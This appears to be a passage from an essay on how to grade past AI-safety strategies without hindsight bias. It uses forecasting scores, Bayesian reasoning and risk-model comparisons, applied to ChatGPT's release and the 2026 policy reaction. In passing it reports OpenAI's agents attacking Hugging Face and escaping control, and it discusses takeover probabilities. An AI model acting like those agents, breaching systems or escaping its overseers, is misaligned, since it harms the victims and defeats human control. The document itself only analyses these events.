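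The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so the attack could have prompted it. But a week is a short time to draft a letter and collect signatures, so the organisers may have started earlier.

Hawley said that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his inquiry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His letter came seven weeks after OpenAI first disclosed its role but two weeks after the detailed reports, which suggests that the investigation influenced him more than the first headlines did. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions that week.

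The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, fails the test. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. An official confirmed the inquiry only on 30 September, and that date alone would make it look like a response to the attack. The attack may have made the inquiry broader or more urgent, but it can't have been the reason the commission started looking at OpenAI.

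The attack's role in the White House accord is harder to judge. President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, in a document with no legal force. The accord came more than two months after the attack and nine days after OpenAI's second escape. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Trump had begun to accept some AI regulation by March, ahead of the November elections, and mentions concerns about children's safety and electricity prices. The attack may have influenced the accord's timing or contents, but treating it as the sole cause leaves out Trump's earlier shift.

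In Kingdon's terms, the attack was a pressing problem, and this time some proposals were ready. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. The law professor Paul Ohm wanted companies to be liable without proof of fault when their agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

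*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, but that answer combines fear of AI with complaints about new buildings and power use. Later in November, House members from both parties formed a group whose work will include examining why AI systems malfunction. The Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill on advanced AI to require more reporting of safety incidents, and might proceed without her Republican co-author.

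These plans fit the lessons people drew from the attack, and incident reporting would directly address California's complaint about undisclosed escapes. But on 1 December they were still plans, and a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China was competing for the same lawmakers' attention. The opportunity in 2023 also looked promising, but some of its results did not last.

### Slow trends and a single shock

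What the July attack revealed is easier to separate from what it caused. The agents' habits had formed during training, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about them. If both companies had kept the attack secret but let Cotra investigate, she would have learned the same things about the agents and changed her mind about the risk just as much. But there would have been no Senate hearing or lawsuit, and fewer people would have changed their minds. OpenAI might have delayed its training runs in either case, so the delay counts as an effect of the attack itself, while the hearing counts as an effect of its publicity.

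The April series has no equivalent of 16 July. AI progress, Anthropic's growth and support for Anthropic within the safety movement all increased over the same two years, and each may have contributed to the others. To separate their effects, a grader would have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced if safety researchers had not gone to Anthropic, and whether another company would have taken its place. The election is an exception, since it has a date and the plan had almost no influence on it.

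But slow trends have an advantage as evidence. METR's graph covers many models from several companies, so one badly designed test is unlikely to have produced it. The attack came from one company's agents under unusual conditions, and a grader can learn from it that such an attack is possible, but not much about how often to expect one. An event's date also becomes less useful for tracing its effects as time passes. Hawley's letter followed the attack closely enough to connect the two, but by December the attack's effect on Congress had mixed with those of a second escape, an election and the Nvidia scandal.

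## Ways to score a strategy without repeating the risk update

Anyone grading an old AI safety strategy has to work out what people expected at the time, and the records are usually thin. Altman called ChatGPT an early demo but didn't say how he thought Google would respond. Karnofsky's account of what scaling policies were meant to achieve differs from the one in the April series. Graders can use such records more carefully, and strategists can leave better ones.

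### Writing the forecast down first

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and its managers worry about starting a race. They could protect themselves and their critics from hindsight in five steps:

1. Choose an event that outsiders can check, such as a rival releasing a free chatbot.
2. Set a deadline and name the source that will settle the question.
3. Give two probabilities for the event, one if the company releases its chatbot and one if it waits.
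4. Decide which results would count as failure, and how to combine several results into one grade.
5. Leave a dated copy with somebody outside the company.

If the managers had written down a 30% chance that a rival would follow within six months, critics couldn't later claim that the managers had known it would happen, and the managers couldn't claim they had been sure it wouldn't.

A prediction has to be worded precisely enough that events could prove it true or false. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" that precisely. The score also depends on the rule for combining results. The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, and its success rate is 48% if only full hits count but 57% if partial hits earn half a point.

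The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) shows how much work this kind of grading takes. The project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In February 2026 the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 meant progress was on schedule and 0.5 meant it was half as fast.

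Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In the scenario, the best score on a coding test rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey in which other forecasters made similar errors. They overestimated scores on the same coding test and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

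Even with the predictions in writing, the graders had choices to make:

- Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. The group averaged by category so that these would not dominate, and got 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.
- The group had published a graph of AI's progress on long coding tasks that contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace on that graph but at 1.04 of the pace that the group's model actually implied.
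- The group had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, before a METR study found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. By late 2025 the speedup was only about what the group had thought it was at the start. In a later reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

A few months earlier, an outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), had been more favorable, calling the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and putting progress about a month behind schedule. Strategists can leave less room for such disagreements by fixing the measures, weights and starting values in advance.

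The AI Futures Project then used the grade to revise its forecast. The scenario's final, rapid phase was to start in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the phase would start in late 2027. This is a proper use of the 2025 results, but also treating them as a successful test of the revised forecast would count them twice.

Later evidence can test it, but the evidence so far conflicts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's own contribution. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version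 of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a contribution by November.

If METR is right, the August model did badly on its first test. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cited data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI was improving at real work much more slowly than the scenario had predicted.

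Accurate forecasts would not show that a strategy worked, either. Suppose the managers of the chatbot company predict a new AI law within a year, and it passes. They understood the politics well, but the law might have passed without their chatbot. Step 3 therefore uses two probabilities, one for releasing the chatbot and one for waiting, though the company can test only the one for the option it chooses. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues called for the whole industry to pause. Accurate forecasts would support their view of how urgent the problem is, but not their view that a pause would solve it.

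### When an advance prediction deserves more weight

Facts often give less support to a theory that somebody adjusted to fit them than to one that predicted them, as Worrall and others have argued. In *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Mortera and Thompson (2025) applied Bayes' rule to an invented murder case, based closely on a real one from California, to work out when this difference matters.

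Someone stabbed a drug dealer in a park at night. The police saw the defendant running away, and he had the victim's blood on his clothes. A local resident had seen nobody else near the park, and the defendant refused to answer questions. The researchers started with even odds of guilt and assigned probabilities to each of these facts. Together, the facts raised the probability that he was the killer to 97%.

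The defendant then says he saw a huge Samoan man kill the dealer, although only about 1% of the city's people are Pacific Islanders. A DNA expert reports that an unidentified bloodstain at the scene is about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than if it came from someone else.

The probability of guilt falls to 36% if the defendant told his story before he knew the DNA result, but stays above 90% if he already knew it. The researchers assumed that a guilty man who didn't know the result would have only a 5% chance of happening to blame a Samoan, while one who knew it would certainly do so. An innocent man who had seen a Samoan would say so in either case. The story is therefore 20 times more probable (1 ÷ 0.05) from that innocent man than from a guilty one if he told it before knowing the result, but equally probable from both if he told it afterward.

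The same applies to OpenAI's defenders. If a manager had written in November 2022 that a good chatbot would bring governments together within a year, the Bletchley summit would be strong evidence that the manager understood politics. An admirer who said only after the summit that the chatbot had brought governments together would deserve much less credit, because anyone who wanted to defend OpenAI could have said so whether or not it was true.

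Mortera and Thompson don't conclude that new evidence is always stronger than old. The blood on the defendant's clothes counts equally whenever the police find it, because his story couldn't have affected whether it was there. New evidence can even be weaker if the people collecting it know which result they want. Forecasters who grade their own predictions and companies that measure their own progress both face the temptation to favor the result they want.

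### Comparing decision-makers with their colleagues

Someone can also forecast well without showing unusual judgement. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said a reader could mistake it for a "basically reasonable history" of the following four years. But if the best-informed people of 2021 already expected much the same, its accuracy is better evidence of their judgement as a group than of Kokotajlo's in particular.

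In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser base a test for political leaders on *relative foresight*, which they define as a decision-maker's ability to anticipate the consequences of a choice, compared with other people who had similar information.

They chose foresight because researchers can check it by comparing a leader's forecasts with what happened. The expected value of a decision depends on the probability of success, how good success would be, and how bad failure would be. Researchers can't objectively say how much a hostage's life or a country's reputation is worth, or what probability of success a perfectly rational leader would have estimated.

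The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A meteorologist who gives a 20% chance of rain scores 0.64 if it rains (0.8²) and 0.04 if it stays dry (0.2²).

A forecaster's score depends on the difficulty of the question as well as on skill. A poor forecaster in the Atacama Desert, where it almost never rains, will usually score better than an excellent one on a stormy mountain. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore compare leaders only with colleagues who faced the same question. They subtract the group's average score from the leader's, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary.

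In 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His officials put the probability that bin Laden was there at 95%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 40%, and Obama put it at 50%. Bin Laden was there, so Obama's Brier score was 0.25. The average of all six scores was 0.15 and the standard deviation was 0.14, which made his judgement 0.74 standard deviations worse than average. Obama's forecast therefore counts slightly against his foresight, even though the raid was his most celebrated foreign policy success. The only lower estimate, 40%, came from a team with orders to be sceptical.

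The opposite happened with the 30,000 extra soldiers Obama sent to Afghanistan in 2009. The policy failed, but he had doubted it more than his generals had, so the failure counts in favour of his foresight. It doesn't show that he was right to send them. A policy that is unlikely to work can be worth trying if enough is at stake, and people disagree about how much was. Vice President Biden opposed the plan, so he may have foreseen the result better than Obama did.

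This method counters outcome bias because a leader doesn't get credit simply for succeeding. But one case is weak evidence, and leaders don't always say what they think. Obama, for example, may have said "fifty-fifty" to protect himself in case the raid failed. To reduce the role of luck, Friedman and Zeckhauser average a leader's standardised scores over many decisions. (The scores in their worked example, −0.74, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.80, average 0.09, not the 0.46 they give.) They weight all decisions equally because they know of no objective way to rank them by importance.

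For ChatGPT, the fairest comparison is with others who had a good chatbot in 2022. Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude that spring and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. That suggests Anthropic worried more than OpenAI about speeding up AI, in which case the boom that followed would be evidence of its foresight. But Anthropic explained its choice publicly in March 2023, after the boom had begun, and the decision to wait doesn't show how likely it thought a boom was. It may also have had other reasons to wait.

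### Keeping some evidence back

Statisticians often test a model on data they didn't use to build it. In *cross-validation*, they divide the data into, say, five parts, fit the model to four and see how well it predicts the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test, then average the errors. This exposes models that have fit chance patterns in the data. Mortera and Thompson give the example of researchers who search a health study for anything interesting and find that people who eat kumquats have better digestion. If the pattern arose by chance, it will probably disappear in new data.

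A grader could study the releases of ChatGPT, Bing and an image generator to estimate how much a public release speeds up rivals, and then check whether her estimate fits GPT-4's release. If it doesn't, her theory explains only the releases she based it on.

There are too few events for this to work well, and they are closely linked. Microsoft could launch Bing's chatbot only because it was OpenAI's partner, and OpenAI was finishing GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT. For measurements that are all equally correlated, statisticians can calculate how many independent ones they are worth:

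number of measurements ÷ (1 + (number − 1) × correlation)

Five events with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent events. Holding one back doesn't provide an independent test, because the other four already contain much of the same information.

A useless theory can also match the events by luck. If it has an even chance of matching each event, it will match four in a row one time in 16. If the grader tries ten such theories, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one matches all four is about 48%. Knowing how the held-back events turned out may also have influenced her choice of theories.

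Dividing the evidence by date is more reliable. A grader can write down a theory now and test it on releases that haven't happened yet, as METR's November report tested the AI Futures Project's August model. The grader has to wait for those releases, and a new release may still be a reaction to earlier ones.

She can also divide the evidence by what it is about. The quality of ChatGPT's answers is mainly evidence of how advanced AI already was, so she can use it to revise her timelines. To test whether the release started a race, she can use separate evidence, such as Google's product plans from before December 2022. Those plans also contain information about AI progress, so she should add them to her risk model once she has finished the test.

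### Scoring under more than one risk model

A grader who worries that her verdict merely reflects her risk model can work out the verdict under at least three risk models: the one people held when they made the decision, the one she holds now, and one held by somebody who disagrees with her. She should keep her other estimates fixed and report whether the verdict changes from good to bad.

For ChatGPT, she could ask how useful the public attention must have been to make up for the lost time. Let *L* be the number of weeks lost and *T* the number of weeks between the release and the arrival of dangerously advanced AI. If every week of preparation is equally useful, the release breaks even when the attention makes the remaining weeks more productive by about

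*L* ÷ *T*

Christiano's highest estimate of the time lost was 4 weeks, and Habryka's was 16. The table combines these estimates with three dates. The first two come from the Metaculus forecasts for superintelligence. The third is 2027, for a critic who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast that AI researchers better than any human team will arrive that year. That milestone comes before superintelligence, so the comparison is rough.

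| Risk model | Time after release | Gain needed if 4 weeks were lost | Gain needed if 16 weeks were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at the time: Metaculus in 2022 | 20 years | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Current: Metaculus in July 2026 | 9 years | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Critic's: Lifland and colleagues | 5 years | 1.5% | 6.2% |

A grader who thinks the attention made preparation 10% more productive reaches a favourable verdict in all six cases. Her verdict may still be wrong, but it doesn't depend on which of these risk models she uses, so she can't have reached it just by becoming more alarmed. A grader who puts the gain at 3% reaches a favourable verdict in the first row, but in the other two rows her verdict depends on whether Christiano or Habryka is right about the time lost. She should say so instead of reporting only the row she believes.

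The table doesn't include the probability of catastrophe. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says he now thinks an AI takeover would be about as likely as not if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That estimate doesn't change the gain needed to break even. His view that AI may improve much faster within a year or two does change it, because it moves him towards the bottom row.

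Only the top row can support an ex ante verdict, and only if the grader's estimate of the time lost is also one that people could reasonably have made in 2022.

TheZvi recommended a similar test for future plans in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A plan is bad if it would take too long if the crucial events happen in 2027, or if it assumes they will happen then and has no fallback.

This method can't correct an assumption that all the models share. For example, all three rows treat every week of preparation as equally useful, which many people dispute. A grader can also make her verdict look secure by choosing a critic whose model is close to her own, so it is better to let the critic supply the numbers.

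### Scoring the release of ChatGPT

An OpenAI employee later told The Atlantic that in November 2022 some staff had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Within five days, a million people had signed up. If the account is accurate, everyone who bet underestimated demand by a factor of at least ten. Whoever guessed 100,000 would still get the best score on relative foresight, so that score means little when everyone is wrong.

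The bets support the view that the boom surprised OpenAI. But they were about users, and OpenAI could have underestimated its audience and still expected a strong reaction from Google. The launch announcement's talk of learning from each release doesn't help much, because it set no target that OpenAI could have missed.

The critics' record from before the launch is no better. Habryka, Alexander and Critch's readers all made their criticisms afterward. Achiam had objected earlier, inside the company, but didn't say so publicly until 2023.

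| Question | What the evidence supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI staff expect in November 2022? | An early demo with far fewer users than it got | What they expected from rivals, investors and governments |
| What had critics predicted? | Achiam thought releases were a terrible idea; Anthropic held Claude back | Whether anyone had put a number on the risk of a race |
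| What did people learn? | Language models were better than most had noticed, and the public wanted them | How ready governments already were to act |
| What did the release cause? | 1–16 weeks of lost time, by two people's guesses, and part of the public attention of 2023 | When a rival would have released something similar |
| Was it a good decision when OpenAI made it? | Too little evidence to say | Whether anyone at OpenAI had warned of a race |
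| Did it do more good than harm? | Yes, if the attention made preparation more productive by 0.4–6.2%, depending on the risk model and the time lost | How much more productive it was |

The third row affects the last one only through the revised date for advanced AI. A grader who wants to criticise the company's foresight has to rely on the first two rows.

### What the scores leave out

One objection to all of these methods is that they favour strategies that leave records. They can score a company that publishes forecasts and launches products in detail, but not a researcher who quietly persuades a laboratory to delay a dangerous model. The effects that are easiest to measure may also be the least important. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the graders could rigorously assess test scores and revenue, but nobody could assess a claim that a model was aligned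 until something went wrong.

This is a serious problem for the effect that matters most. Suppose a strategy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The chance of survival rises from 90% to 91%, so survival is only 1.01 times as probable if the strategy worked. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 80 million lives on average, but the outcome would be almost no evidence of whether the strategy achieved it. A grader who relies on a general impression can't observe the reduction either. The scoring methods at least require her to say where her estimate of it comes from.

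An evaluator can score a strategy without repeating the risk update by checking its intermediate effects, such as whether safety institutes gained access to models before release or whether rivals adopted a safeguard. How much these changes reduce the risk of catastrophe is a separate assumption that critics can challenge. People whose work is confidential can leave a sealed, dated forecast with a trusted outsider so that they can get credit for the work later.

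The more serious danger is that people will count an unknown effect as zero. If donors then reward only what they can score, strategists will choose projects that produce good scores. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) avoids counting unknowns as zero when it grades a well-known essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

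Graders of ChatGPT's release could do the same. If they found a Google document from 2022 that scheduled a public chatbot for the following January, they would lower their estimates of both the harm and the benefit that OpenAI's release caused. If they found an OpenAI memo from October 2022 warning of a race, they would judge the decision more harshly based on what OpenAI knew beforehand, but they wouldn't change their estimate of how many weeks were lost because of the release.
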